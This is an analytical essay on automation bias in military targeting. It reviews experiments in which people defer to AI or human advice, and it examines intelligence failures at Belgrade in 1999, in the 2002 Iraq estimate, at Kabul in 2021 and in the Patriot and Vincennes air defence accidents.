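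The rate at which people reject correct advice is much less certain. Kahn and colleagues report "algorithm aversion" in 44.4 per cent of rounds for cadets and 45.1 per cent for the public, and conclude that the groups hardly differed. But the cadets' figure is 229 of 516 rounds, and random assignment would have given them correct advice in only about 258. If all 229 were true rejections, the cadets' first answers must have been wrong in almost nine out of ten of the rounds with correct advice, although they had scored 77 per cent in practice.

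The paper describes selecting rounds in which the advice contradicted the first answer, but the published count more likely includes cadets who answered correctly, got the same answer from the AI and kept theirs. Kahn and colleagues also caution that keeping an answer can reflect confidence in it rather than distrust of the software. The experiment therefore supports a conclusion about how often people adopted wrong advice but shows little about algorithm aversion.

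### Were the cadets less biased, or just better at the task?

Members of the public may have been sensible to defer to the software, given what they knew about it and about themselves. Their practice score was 52 per cent, barely better than guessing, and a person who is guessing loses nothing by deferring to software with "extensive testing and training". They had no way of knowing that it was right only half the time. Cadets who could identify three aircraft in four had more to lose by deferring.

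Skill also affects the switching rate directly. Suppose that when advice contradicted them, both groups would adopt it 20 per cent of the time if it was wrong and 50 per cent of the time if it was right. At their practice scores, the public would then switch in about 17 per cent of rounds and the cadets in about 13 per cent, because the public made more mistakes for the advice to correct.

The comparison limited to wrong advice avoids that problem, and its gap remained after adjusting for practice score. But five rounds measure skill poorly. If people answered five questions by tossing a coin, their scores would vary with a standard deviation of about 22 percentage points. The public's scores had a standard deviation of 25 points, so most of the variation among them was probably luck. Adjusting for such a noisy score removes only part of any real difference in skill.

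The two groups also took the test three years apart, the public in 2022 and the cadets in 2025. Kahn and colleagues defend the comparison by arguing that the aircraft task does not depend on knowledge of technology and that the average person's understanding of AI has changed little. The first argument addresses the ability to recognise aircraft but not the willingness to trust software. The second is hard to reconcile with their own remark that greater exposure to AI tools since 2022 "undoubtedly" accounts for some of the cadets' higher scores on AI background.

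The experiment could not show that West Point's training made the cadets less prone to automation bias, even if they were, because the academy selects its students and 45 per cent of those invited took part, for a small bonus in their course marks. The cadets were also not working analysts. Their average age was 22, and they faced ten aircraft, with no queue of other targets and no commander waiting for an answer.

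A one-sentence description of each adviser influenced the cadets more than the public. The cadets changed their minds in 8.5 per cent of rounds when the adviser was described as well tested and in 4.6 per cent when it was described as still undergoing testing. For the public, the figures were 11.7 and 11.4 per cent. Good judgement requires giving more weight to a better-tested system, provided the description is true, but in this experiment the description had no bearing on accuracy. An analyst may respond in the same way when a supplier says that its software has passed extensive tests.

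### Simulated decisions to kill

People deferred to the machine far more often in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024). Participants were reminded that mistakes could kill children, then imagined directing armed drones. In each of 12 trials, they saw eight aerial images for 0.65 seconds each, four with an enemy symbol and four with an ally symbol. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to remember whether it had shown enemies or civilian allies. A robot agreed or disagreed with their answer at random. Participants then answered again and chose whether to fire a missile.

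The first experiment had 135 participants, who met either a life-sized robot or a projection of it, and the second had 423 participants online. When the robot disagreed, participants reversed their identification in 58.3 per cent of cases in the first experiment and 67.3 per cent in the second. Accuracy fell from 72.1 to 53.8 per cent in the first experiment and from 65.0 to 41.3 per cent in the second. When the robot agreed, participants kept about 98 per cent of their answers.

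The paper does not report how often participants adopted wrong advice or rejected right advice, but the first experiment's figures allow an estimate. Participants reversed their first answer in 58.3 per cent of disagreements. Accuracy fell by 18.3 points, which is the difference between reversals of right answers and reversals of wrong ones, so these made up 38.3 and 20.0 per cent of disagreements. If first answers in these trials were as accurate as the overall 72.1 per cent, participants adopted about 53 per cent of the contradicting advice that was wrong and rejected about 28 per cent of the contradicting advice that was right.

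By the same calculation, people in the second experiment adopted 70 per cent of wrong advice and rejected 38 per cent of right advice. This would mean that they gave up right answers more readily than wrong ones. The paper's own analysis found the reverse, so this estimate is less reliable than the one for the first experiment.

Random advice deserves no weight, so the participants relied on the robot too much. They had little chance of discovering this because nobody told them which answers were correct. Although the robot warned that it could make mistakes, participants in the second experiment rated its ability at 3.78 out of 5 and their own at 2.85. In both experiments, participants who reversed their first answers had been less confident in them than those who kept theirs.

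Participants also could not look at the symbol again after it disappeared, so the task does not measure failure to check. They could only decide whether to trust their own memory or the robot, whereas an analyst with a doubtful nomination can often open another image. Holbrook and colleagues acknowledge that their task does not resemble real military procedures for identifying threats. It does show how readily people will give up a correct judgement about killing when they feel unsure and a machine contradicts them. Participants gave up a judgement of "ally" less readily than one of "enemy", which suggests some reluctance to kill on the robot's advice.

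### A targeting task with a way to check

In *Effects of Imperfect Automation on Decision Making in a Simulated Command and Control Task* (2007), Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman used a task closer to an analyst's job. Eighteen participants matched enemy units with friendly units that could attack them, under time pressure. Some versions of the software organised the relevant information, and others recommended a decision. Both kinds helped when they were right. When the software was right 80 per cent of the time, its errors reduced accuracy more if it recommended a decision than if it organised information. When it was right 60 per cent of the time, errors of both kinds reduced accuracy.

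Parasuraman, de Visser and colleagues (2012), in *Dopamine Beta Hydroxylase Genotype Identifies Individuals Less Susceptible to Bias*, gave 100 adults aged 18 to 28 a targeting task. A map showed three enemy units, nine friendly units and a headquarters. Participants had 10 seconds to pick the most dangerous enemy and the best artillery unit to engage it. The software displayed a recommended pairing, such as "E2-A3", beside the map. Participants could click an "Information" button to see the distances they needed to verify the recommendation.

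On average across the whole sample, people chose correctly about 83 per cent of the time unaided, 94 per cent with software that was always right, and 89 per cent with software that was right four times in five. Imperfect advice appeared to help overall, although some of the gain may have come from practice, because everyone did the unaided trials first.

If accuracy stayed near 94 per cent on trials with correct advice, the overall figure implies that it fell to about 69 per cent on trials with wrong advice, well below the unaided 83 per cent. An armed force might be right to adopt this software based on the overall score, but it would also need to know that its analysts had become worse at judging the cases the software got wrong.

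The researchers had selected participants with one of two versions of a gene that affects the balance of certain chemicals in the brain. One group clicked "Information" more often and did better when the advice was wrong. The groups did equally well when the advice was right, so their overall difference of 2.3 points implies a difference of about 11 or 12 points when it was wrong. Small studies of single genes have often failed to replicate, so an army should not use this result to screen analysts. The study more plausibly shows that people differ a great deal in how often they check advice, and that checking helps.

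### How accuracy and rare errors affect reliance

A more accurate machine tends to make people worse at catching its mistakes. In a 2016 review that Kahn and colleagues quote, Lyell and Coiera reported that people made significantly more automation bias errors with software that was "constantly highly accurate" than with software whose accuracy varied. Rovira and colleagues' results are consistent with this, because people did worse with recommendations than with organised information at the higher reliability level.

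A more accurate system can be safer even if analysts check its nominations less carefully. Suppose one system is wrong on 20 of every 100 nominations, and wary analysts accept half of the wrong ones, so 10 mistakes get through. If a better system is wrong on 2 of every 100, and trusting analysts accept nine-tenths of the wrong ones, about 2 mistakes get through.

The danger comes when the software becomes less accurate but analysts trust it as much as before. If the better software is used in an unfamiliar region, or starts using an outdated database, and its errors rise to 20 in 100, the trusting team lets 18 of them through. Analysts who have rarely seen the software fail have had little reason to practise looking for failures, and they may not hear that conditions have changed.

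The laboratory rates are hard to apply to real operations because the advice in the experiments was often wrong, half the time in the aircraft and drone experiments and a fifth of the time in the 2012 targeting task. People who see one error in every 50 or 100 nominations may well accept a larger share of those errors, so rates such as West Point's 8 per cent could be too low for a system that is usually right.

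### Difficulty, workload and time pressure

People lean on advice more when the task is hard. In Horowitz and Kahn's experiment, switching rose by about three percentage points in the more difficult rounds. Those rounds differed from the easier ones in both the time available and how much of the aircraft was hidden, so the result does not isolate the effect of time pressure. In some, one of the identifying features was completely hidden, so it was reasonable for people to take advice because they had less information. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* reports two experiments on sorting shapes in which people also sought automated help more on difficult tasks and were more influenced by it. Valid cues made them more efficient, but unreliable ones could hinder them.

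Workload affects whether people monitor a machine. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of earlier experiments, found that complacency sets in when people have several tasks at once and manual work competes with the automated task for their attention. An analyst who must write up one target while software processes the next faces these conditions. Giving the analyst fewer simultaneous tasks may help, since they might check the software's output well if they had only one thing to do.

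Time constraints, difficulty, workload and stress can make automation bias either better or worse, according to a 2024 brief by Kahn and colleagues. A person in a hurry may accept a recommendation to save time, or may ignore it and act on a first impression, as the crew of the *Vincennes* did. Shorter deadlines therefore make poor decisions more likely, but the deadline alone is not enough to predict which of the two reliance rates will rise.

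### How far expertise protects people

Skill at the task gives some protection. In Horowitz and Kahn's experiment, participants who got every practice aircraft wrong switched more than 25 per cent of the time after AI advice, while those with a perfect practice score switched 18 per cent of the time. The skilled group switched more often when the AI was well tested (about 20 per cent) than when it was still undergoing testing (16 per cent).

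General knowledge of AI has a less regular effect. The predicted switching rate was 20 per cent for people with the least background in AI, 25 per cent for those with a modest amount, and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn suggest that newcomers distrust the technology, that people with a little knowledge become overconfident in it, and that people with more knowledge understand its limits. If so, a short introductory course could make some analysts more reliant on AI. The differences are modest, though, and they concern how often people switched rather than how often they made mistakes.

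Professional experience can reduce the bias but does not remove it. The 2010 review found it in both novices and experts. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists classified breast scans with suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. When the suggestions were right, radiologists at every level of experience classified about 80 per cent of the scans correctly. When the suggestions were wrong, the least experienced group classified about 20 per cent correctly and the most experienced about 45 per cent.

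Intelligence analysts may learn less from experience than radiologists do about which software labels to doubt. A radiologist often learns from a biopsy whether a reading was correct, but an analyst may never find out who was in a building that an air strike destroyed.

### Seeing the advice first

In both the aircraft and the drone experiments, participants committed to an answer before they saw any advice, but an analyst who receives a machine-nominated target usually sees the label first. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato et al., 2022) compared these two orders in a study of 19 veterinary radiologists who read X-rays with the help of an AI tool. Those who recorded a provisional finding before they saw the tool's output were less likely to agree with it.

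Giving an answer before seeing the tool's advice made people less likely to follow it, whether it was right or wrong, so it did not make them better at telling good advice from bad. The study was small and did not involve targeting. Still, it suggests that experiments that collect a first answer understate how often people would adopt wrong advice at a workstation that shows the machine's label from the start. These experiments may also overstate how often people would reject right advice there.

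### Human advisers and lasting effects

Much of this deference may be to advice in general rather than to machines. In the West Point comparison, cadets switched in 6.5 per cent of rounds with AI advice and 6.1 per cent with advice from a human analyst. The public's rates were 12.1 and 11.1 per cent, and neither difference was statistically significant. In the full nine-country sample, people switched most often for a well-trained human analyst, but they preferred the AI among advisers still being tested.

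*Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025) also found that advice from a machine and advice from a person had similar effects, here after people had worked with their adviser for much longer. For three months, 62 US military cadets did command-and-control exercises with an assistant that helped with tasks such as target validation. The assistant was a robot for 41 of them and a person for 21. The cadets then had to trade soldiers' lives against civilians' lives in an imaginary war. After the assistant recommended minimising total deaths, 49 per cent of those with the robot and 48 per cent of those with the human changed their choice.

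The assistant then gave the opposite advice, to minimise civilian deaths, and 28 of the 30 cadets who had moved changed their choice again. These changes do not count as errors, because the moral dilemma has no agreed right answer. Some cadets might also have changed their minds anyway, and the study had no comparison group that answered three times without advice. But the near-equal figures for robot and human fit the aircraft results. If people defer to colleagues about as readily as to software, a second analyst who reads the first one's conclusion before opening the file may provide much less of a check than an independent reviewer would.

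The advice in most of these experiments was a short label or a simple choice. A large language model can also give a fluent written argument for its conclusion, which might help the reader notice a weak inference or make that inference more convincing. Results from one-word labels cannot show which effect would be stronger for an analyst reading a target summary.

People can also keep making a machine's errors after they stop using it. *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* reports three experiments in which people classified images with help from software that made systematic errors. They accepted its output even when it was noticeably wrong. In the third experiment, people who had used the software kept making its mistakes after the researchers took it away, and the errors did not fade over the following trials. The bias also spread to images that fit either category equally well.

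If targeting analysts learn in the same way, turning off the software for a few cases would not show how they would have judged those cases had they never used it. Better comparisons would be a colleague who had never used the software or the analyst's own record from before it arrived, if the unit had kept one.

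## What did earlier failures teach, and were the lessons kept?

Intelligence agencies passed on wrong targets and conclusions long before software proposed any. In several cases, one person or office made a claim and everyone after them treated it as established, much as people in the experiments treated a machine's label. Official inquiries have reconstructed some of these failures step by step and recommended remedies, so we can also trace what happened to those remedies.

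### Belgrade, 1999: how an estimate became a fact

On 7 May 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, an American B-2 bomber dropped five satellite-guided bombs on the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three journalists and injuring 20 embassy staff. The bombs hit the building the crew had aimed at, which the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) had nominated in the belief that it was the headquarters of the Federal Directorate for Supply and Procurement, an agency that supported the Yugoslav military. CIA director George Tenet told Congress that the agency did not normally assemble target packages on its own and had no written procedure for doing so (*DCI Statement on the Belgrade Chinese Embassy Bombing*, 1999).

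The officers had a street address, Bulevar Umetnosti 2, but an air strike needs coordinates, and none of their three maps showed the directorate. According to the *State Dept. Report on Accidental Bombing of Chinese Embassy*, which an American envoy presented in Beijing that June, an intelligence officer found the known addresses of two hotels and the Serbian Socialist Party headquarters, about a mile to the east. The officer drew parallel lines from these buildings to Bulevar Umetnosti and assumed that house numbers would line up between the streets. This method works only if parallel streets share one numbering sequence, with odd and even numbers on the same sides. Some of these assumptions were false, and the officer located the target at the embassy, about 300 metres from the real directorate.

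Soldiers learn this technique for finding distant points in the field, where an approximate position will do. Nobody described or questioned the method at the three CIA meetings where the nomination was reviewed. The package carried no warning about the location, so reviewers at the US European Command and the Joint Staff assumed it was accurate. Hamre, then deputy secretary of defense, testified in *Inadvertent Bombing of the Chinese Embassy in Belgrade, Yugoslavia, May 7, 1999* (1999) that senior officers would have questioned the location if the folder had named the method. An analyst who receives coordinates and a label from software, with no explanation of how it produced them, is in much the same position as those officers.

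The State Department also attributes the lack of questions to everyone's high confidence in the procedures, because so many earlier locations had been correct. In the laboratory studies, software's good record likewise made people worse at catching its occasional errors.

### Three checks with the same blind spot

Reviewers checked the nomination and found no problem. They searched several databases for embassies, hospitals and other protected places near the coordinates, and studied satellite images for flags or seals. European Command also compared the coordinates on the target sheet with those in a database.

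The databases still listed the embassy at its pre-1996 address, about four miles away. The images showed what looked like an ordinary office building. Comparing coordinates could not have exposed the mistake, because it only matched the sheet against what an analyst at the national mapping agency had entered. Tenet called this process circular. The target database and the no-strike list were not independent either, and the old address had spread from one to the other. The 1999 failure resembles the earlier hypothetical example, in which the reviewers all consulted one faulty database.

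Independent evidence of the embassy's location was easy to find. Its address was in the phone book and the diplomatic list, American officials had visited the building, and a 1997 intelligence report gave the correct address, though nobody had entered it in a database. But the reviewers were asking whether anything protected stood near the directorate, and nobody asked what stood at the coordinates. If they had, they would have checked a phone book or asked a colleague who had served in Belgrade.

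Tenet also explained why the databases were out of date. Agencies built them to catalogue targets, so they paid less attention to places that forces should avoid. Staff considered maintaining the databases unrewarding, and managers often cut this work first when resources were tight.

### The officer who raised doubts

One intelligence officer suspected a mistake. He was not responsible for the target and learned of the nomination by chance, but he remembered seeing information that the directorate was a block away. According to the CIA, he telephoned an officer at the task force in Naples on 4 May and said he was trying to resolve the discrepancy. That evening he found information that supported his suspicion, but he left for training on 6 and 7 May without passing it on. When he returned on the afternoon of 7 May, he learned that the building was on that night's target list. He reached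 a different officer in Naples, but the bomber was already on its way.

People in Europe later said they had understood him to mean that the building might not be the headquarters but was still a legitimate target belonging to the directorate. According to a New York Times investigation, summarised in *New York Times Reports on Embassy Bombing Investigation* by the media-criticism group FAIR, he had raised the alarm earlier, eight days before the bombing, with an official at the mapping agency. That official tried and failed to arrange a meeting between him and the officer who had located the building. Officers in Naples told the newspaper that he had not made his questions sound serious enough to take the target off the list.

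The officer had to persuade people by telephone that the location was wrong, though they had never asked for his opinion and nobody had been required to show that it was right. He knew only that the building was probably not the directorate, and did not know that it was an embassy. His doubt should have been enough to hold the strike, but the officers in Naples had no rule for handling it.

Dejevsky (2000), in *CIA sacks officer over China embassy bombing*, reports that in April 2000 the CIA dismissed one officer, reprimanded six managers and commended the man who had raised the doubts. A lawyer for one of those disciplined accused the agency of producing scapegoats. Dejevsky also reports that Beijing had never fully accepted that the bombing was a mistake. Its preferred theory was that Washington suspected the embassy of passing intelligence to the Serbs and attacked it deliberately. If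 that were true, the case would not be evidence about careless checking. The American accounts come from the government responsible, but they are detailed and embarrassing to it, and the doubting officer's calls are more consistent with a mistake than with a deliberate attack.

### What changed after Belgrade

Tenet announced faster procedures for correcting critical database entries. American agencies would report whenever a foreign embassy moved or opened, and in future wars the United States would ask other governments to help locate their buildings. Hamre suggested that each target folder might describe how analysts had found the location. He also suggested a higher standard for city office buildings than for oil refineries, which are hard to mistake for anything else.

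Hamre's proposal addresses the general problem better than Tenet's measures do, because it would expose a weak method even if every database were wrong. The Joint Chiefs' 2016 standards partly overlap with Hamre's proposal, since they require a separate vetting step and documented sources. No public data show how many wrongly located targets vetting has caught, so its effect is unknown.

Several of the announced measures also applied only to embassies. They would not alert anyone that a barracks had become a clinic or, as at Minab in 2026, that a building once part of a naval base had become a school. ProPublica, citing visual investigations, reported that maps had marked it as a school since at least 2013. In March 2026, ProPublica could not establish whether the building was on the no-strike list.

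### The 2002 estimate: how a hypothesis became a presumption

The Belgrade error began with one officer's calculation, but almost every American intelligence agency shared the mistaken assumption about Iraq's weapons. In October 2002 the agencies issued a National Intelligence Estimate, their most authoritative form of joint judgement, in which they said that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons. Most of them also judged that it was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme. After the invasion, investigators found no evidence that Iraq had tried to rebuild the nuclear programme, no biological weapons stockpiles and no substantial chemical ones.

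The Senate Intelligence Committee spent a year investigating the estimate, and the Toledo Blade (2004) covered its findings that July. A presidential commission under Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb, known as the WMD Commission, reported in March 2005. Its *Case Study* of Iraq criticises analysts for letting the hypothesis that Saddam Hussein still had weapons of mass destruction harden into a presumption, after which they in effect demanded evidence that Iraq did *not* have them. It does not blame analysts for starting from that hypothesis, given that he had used chemical weapons, lied about his programmes and obstructed inspectors.

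Iraq was buying high-strength aluminium tubes that could be used in centrifuges to enrich uranium. The tubes had the same dimensions and material as those in conventional rockets that Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996. When Iraq said the tubes were for rockets, analysts called this a cover story. Iraq would have said this whether or not it was true, so the statement could not help anyone choose between the two explanations. The match with the declared rockets could have helped, but analysts effectively set it aside. The WMD Commission concluded that they had built a theory that was almost impossible to disprove.

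### Judgements stacked on judgements

The Senate committee called another fault "layering", in which analysts build an assessment on earlier ones without carrying over their uncertainty. The estimate said that Iraq had resumed making chemical agents and might have stockpiled as much as 500 tonnes. This rested largely on a judgement that Iraq might have been moving chemical weapons in the spring of 2002, which itself rested largely on a judgement that a particular kind of tanker truck was a possible sign of weapons activity. Readers of the estimate could not have known how much its conclusions about chemical weapons depended on the judgement about the truck.

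Confidence should fall quickly with each added inference. Suppose, using invented numbers, that there is a 70 per cent chance that the truck indicates weapons activity, a 70 per cent chance that such activity means Iraq is moving weapons, and a 70 per cent chance that moving them means it is making more. The chance that the whole chain holds is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34 per cent. That is the most this argument can contribute to the probability that Iraq is making more weapons, though the probability itself could be higher because Iraq could be making them even if the chain fails. An analyst who writes "likely" at every step makes a weak argument sound strong.

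A machine nomination can hide the same kind of chain. One algorithm detects a vehicle, another links it to a phone, and a third scores the phone's owner, but the analyst sees only one label. The score on the screen accounts for the uncertainty at each step only if the engineers designed it to.

Repetition also made weak evidence look stronger. Almost all the information on Iraq's supposed mobile biological laboratories came from one source, code-named Curveball, who had made it up. The President's Daily Brief, a set of short intelligence articles the president receives each morning, could cover the same subject day after day. The WMD Commission warned that this gives an impression of confirmation even when every report has the same source. It also found that information from another known fabricator had stayed in circulation because no uniform rule required agencies to recall or reissue discredited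 reports. The Belgrade databases had a similar weakness, since correct information existed but nothing ensured that it reached the records other people relied on.

### Tools that nobody used

In 2002, the agencies already had ways to challenge a shared assumption. A devil's advocate argues against the prevailing view, and a red team does the same as a group, sometimes by taking the adversary's perspective. The Senate committee found that nobody had used either to question whether Iraq had active weapons programmes. The agencies had little time. They began work on the estimate on 12 September and approved it on 1 October, without sending it to outside experts. The vice chairman of the council that managed the estimate told the committee that outside reviewers would have been "an amen chorus".

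The CIA asked contractors to analyse the aluminium tubes, but they worked for one day, used only information from the CIA, and did not question the other agencies about their analysis. The committee treated this as another example of groupthink. Even excellent contractors would have added little under those conditions. The committee also criticised the CIA for testing the tubes without experts from the Department of Energy, who knew most about centrifuges. One CIA analyst told the committee that the agency was trying to prove things it wanted to prove.

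The inquiries also found that managers who approved a report often had not seen the raw intelligence behind it, and that they tended to edit senior analysts' work without reviewing its substance. The analysts' good reputation led to less checking, as the reputation of the procedures had in Belgrade.

### From the reform law to Directive 203

On the day the Senate committee published its findings, John McLaughlin, the CIA's deputy director, said the agency had added devil's-advocate reviews to all future national estimates, the Toledo Blade reported. He also defended the original judgements as "not unreasonable" at the time.

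In December 2004, Congress made alternative analysis a legal duty. The *Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act of 2004* gave the new Director of National Intelligence 180 days to establish a process and put someone in charge of ensuring that agencies conduct red-team analysis "as appropriate". That qualifier leaves much to officials' judgement, so the rule is weakest when they all agree. In 2002, the people who might have ordered a challenge saw no need for one.

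Another section requires the director to make someone responsible for the quality of finished intelligence. Under the U.S. Code's *Assignment of responsibilities relating to analytic integrity*, reviewers should check whether a report used all available sources, described their reliability, expressed uncertainty properly, separated evidence from assumptions and included alternatives where appropriate. Intelligence Community Directive 203, which the director issued in 2007 and revised in 2015, turned these points into standards for analysts across the agencies. The current version also covers the quality of data and methods. For the Belgrade package, that standard would have required the officer to explain the parallel lines.

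The law that set standards for intelligence analysis may not apply to a target package. It covers finished intelligence products, a term that clearly includes a national estimate but less clearly includes a target file in a military command. Analysts who learn the standards in training may apply them to targeting work, but nobody appears to have measured how often they do.

It is also hard to find evidence that the reforms have worked for the reports they do cover. Under the U.S. Code, the director briefs the congressional intelligence committees each year on the findings of the reviews, so most of the results stay out of public view. Reviewers can check whether a report contains an alternative explanation, but an analyst can add one after making up their mind. Finding out whether the procedures improve accuracy takes controlled trials, which researchers have run on some structured techniques.

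### Kabul, 2021: a remedy built and then dismantled

In August 2021, as US forces were leaving Afghanistan, an American drone strike in Kabul killed an aid worker and nine members of his family, seven of them children. The strike team was expecting an attack. It had followed the aid worker's white Toyota for hours and interpreted his ordinary errands as preparations for one. Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force inspector general, reviewed the strike for the Pentagon. He found no violation of the law and blamed mistakes in execution combined with confirmation bias and poor communication.

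Said proposed a red team within the strike cell to question what their colleagues thought they were seeing. This would fix part of what went wrong in Belgrade, because a doubter would have a recognised role and would not have to work out whom to telephone. But a red team that watches the same video and has the same tip about a white Toyota may reach the same conclusion. To do better, its members would need independent evidence, such as where the driver worked, and the authority to delay a strike while they looked for it.

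According to ProPublica, the Kabul strike and a New York Times investigation of other air strikes led the Pentagon to adopt the Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response Action Plan in 2022. The plan included measures to avoid misidentifying targets by countering cognitive biases such as confirmation bias. It provided for staff to map the civilian presence in an area before an attack and to use the findings of later investigations in training. Former personnel said these staff would also have checked and updated the no-strike list before a war with Iran, the same work whose neglect Tenet had described in 1999.

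Former personnel described to ProPublica what had become of the teams by March 2026.

| | Before the cuts | By March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Whole mission | About 200 people | About 90 per cent gone |
| Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, the coordinating office | About 30 of those 200 | Exists "mostly on paper", without a budget |
| Central Command, which ran the war with Iran | 10 | Cut to 1, then "a handful" of posts refilled for the war |
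| Most other commands | Teams or advisers at several commands | No more than one adviser |

If the 90 per cent figure is right, about 20 people remained. These numbers come from people who lost their jobs or opposed the cuts, and the Pentagon did not respond to ProPublica's questions. The Defense Department cannot formally close the centre without Congress's approval, so the centre still exists in law.

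The mission's supporters say it would almost certainly have reduced civilian deaths. Wes Bryant, a former adviser at the centre, gave Senate aides an example of the mission's influence. He said that Admiral Frank Bradley, then head of the Joint Special Operations Command, ordered reviews of strikes that had harmed civilians and changed procedures because of them. This is evidence that the mission changed what at least one command did, but it does not show that fewer civilians died. The Stimson Center, a research institute, also found some of the new policies hard to monitor from outside. Critics argued that the laws of war and existing targeting rules already protected civilians and that more oversight could make commanders hesitate.

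Later strike figures cannot settle the dispute. In Somalia, monitors counted 21 American strikes and 189 deaths in 2024, then at least 125 strikes and as many as 359 deaths in the first year of Trump's second term. Deaths per strike fell from 9 to about 3, but the totals do not separate civilians from fighters. The administration also loosened the rules for using force while it was cutting the teams. The centre opened in 2023 and the cuts began in early 2025, so the plan had less than two years to show results.

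### Patriot and the *Vincennes*: trust and distrust both failed

In Belgrade, Iraq and Kabul, people made the claims themselves or took them from records, but in two air defence accidents the claim came from a machine. In their 2024 brief, Kahn and colleagues compare the Army's Patriot missile system with the Navy's Aegis. Both systems detect aircraft and missiles by radar, help to classify them and can fire without human action if the crew allows it. The two services taught their crews very different attitudes to the systems.

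The Army's guidance for the Patriot missile system made automatic engagement the default, because a crew facing a ballistic missile has very little time. Training emphasised "rote drills", and Patriot's success in the 1991 Gulf War had given crews confidence in it. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot was involved in three friendly-fire incidents. In two of them the system misclassified coalition aircraft, and three people died. In some of the incidents it was in semi-automatic mode, so a human operator had confirmed the engagement of a mislabelled track. These operators made errors of commission, although the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, found in 2005 that displays, software and operating rules had also contributed. The board recommended more operator involvement and control.

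The Navy already worked much as the board recommended. Several sailors helped identify each radar track, even when Aegis could do it automatically, and they were taught that parts of the system might fail. The crew of the *Vincennes* still misidentified the Iranian airliner in 1988. According to Kahn and colleagues, Aegis showed the airliner climbing, while the crew reported a military aircraft descending. The Navy later funded research on decision-making under stress, including better displays and team training. Kahn and colleagues do not give figures for either service on whether accidents became less likely.

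A general instruction to distrust machines would therefore have been a poor lesson to draw from Patriot. When a machine contradicts its operators, they are wrong in *wa* + (1 − *w*)*r* of cases, where, as before, *w* is the share of contradicting advice that is wrong, *a* the rate of adopting wrong advice and *r* the rate of rejecting right advice. Distrust lowers *a* but raises *r*. If the machine is wrong in one disagreement out of ten, distrust reduces the total number of mistakes only if it lowers *a* by more than nine percentage points for every point it adds to *r*. If the machine is wrong in half of disagreements, a one-point drop in *a* offsets a one-point rise in *r*.

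The two kinds of mistake are rarely equally harmful. In these accidents, both crews came to believe that a harmless aircraft was hostile, the Patriot operators by accepting a machine's claim of a threat and the sailors by rejecting data that pointed the other way. A 1991 Navy manual told crews that if time was short and an aircraft did not give the correct identification signal, they "must assume that the contact is an enemy". A rule requiring stronger evidence for "hostile" than for "civilian", whoever proposes the label, would have made both errors less likely. It would also add a risk, because a crew that waits for more evidence may be hit by a real missile.

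Two accidents 15 years apart cannot prove that the services' training caused them. The ships and batteries faced different threats, and both systems worked well for long periods. But the accidents do show that either mistake can happen when a human is in charge of the final decision, as was true in both services in at least some of these cases.

### Lessons that people learned too well

Some of these failures happened partly because analysts applied the lesson of an earlier one. In November 1990 American analysts judged that Iraq was unlikely to have a nuclear weapon until the late 1990s, because they had not detected a formal, coordinated programme. After the Gulf War they discovered that Iraq had been much closer than almost anyone expected. They concluded that a lack of evidence might mean successful concealment. The WMD Commission found that by 2002 they were treating contradictory information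 as a sign of further concealment. The Senate committee thought that criticism of the agencies for missing the September 11 plot had probably strengthened this bias.

The crew of the *Vincennes* also had the example of a recent failure. An Iraqi jet had struck another American ship, the *Stark*, a year earlier. The *Vincennes* sailors were already fighting Iranian vessels and had received warnings of an attack, so the danger of waiting too long must have seemed obvious. Patriot crews overlearned the lesson of a success, the system's record in 1991.

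In each case people learned which way the last error had gone, which gave them a reason to accept one kind of claim more readily. Advice to separate evidence from assumptions, or to say how a location was found, favours neither answer, so it is less likely to cause the opposite mistake. Analysts whose unit has just attacked a school on a machine's recommendation may draw the first kind of lesson and start rejecting everything the machine recommends.

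### Did the lessons fail, or did nobody apply them?

Inquiries have recommended much the same things for decades. The Senate committee noted that panels on India's 1998 nuclear tests, on ballistic missiles and on the September 11 attacks had already identified many of the weaknesses it found. Randy Pherson, a former CIA specialist in alternative analysis, spoke of the "startling sameness" of such recommendations at a conference shortly before the WMD Commission reported (Voice of America, 2005). The commission's report added 74 recommendations. A separate review, published by the CIA, raised the question of whether the flawed work on Iraq was a one-time problem or a symptom of deeper ones.

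The record suggests that lessons went unapplied in two cases. Before the Iraq war, the agencies could have used devil's advocates and red teams but did not, so the prewar estimate is not evidence that these methods fail. The civilian-harm plan lost most of its staff before anyone could measure its results. If the absence of its teams contributed to a later wrong strike, that would be evidence against the cuts, not against the plan. Showing this would require evidence that the teams would have found that particular error.

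It is less clear whether the lessons of the Belgrade embassy bombing were kept. The United States updated its records of embassies, so it probably kept the lesson as officials framed it. Keeping the broader principle, that a no-strike list needs as much care as a target list, depended on people continuing to do dull work between wars. Agencies adopted the analytic standards, but there is no public proof that they help.

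Recommendations also recur because the commissions looked mainly at what they were instructed to examine. Silberman told reporters that his commission's orders did not cover how policymakers had used the intelligence, Voice of America reported. An inquiry limited to analysts will tend to produce recommendations for analysts, even if people above them demanded quick or certain answers. In targeting, the equivalent would be to retrain the analyst without asking who set the daily quota or the time allowed for each file.

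### The cases that inquiries do not study

Anyone who knows the outcome can find the assumption that somebody should have tested. The WMD Commission called hindsight "an occupational hazard" of its own work. A more serious problem is that investigators study failures and seldom examine cases where analysts had the same habits and no harm followed. If reviewers nearly always accept a location without asking how a colleague found it, they will have done so before most successes as well as most disasters.

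Hamre's testimony is unusual because it gives both the number of targets attacked and the number of known location errors. NATO attacked more than 900 targets in the campaign, and officers approving targets did not normally question how analysts had located them. Hamre knew of one case, the embassy, in which a legitimate target had been placed in the wrong building. By that count, not questioning the locations did harm about once in 900 targets.

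The true rate could be higher. Hamre listed 30 incidents of unintended damage, and in 14 of them investigators had not yet determined whether people or equipment were at fault. Bombing the wrong office building would also have attracted far less attention if it had been empty or had belonged to a Yugoslav company instead of being an embassy.

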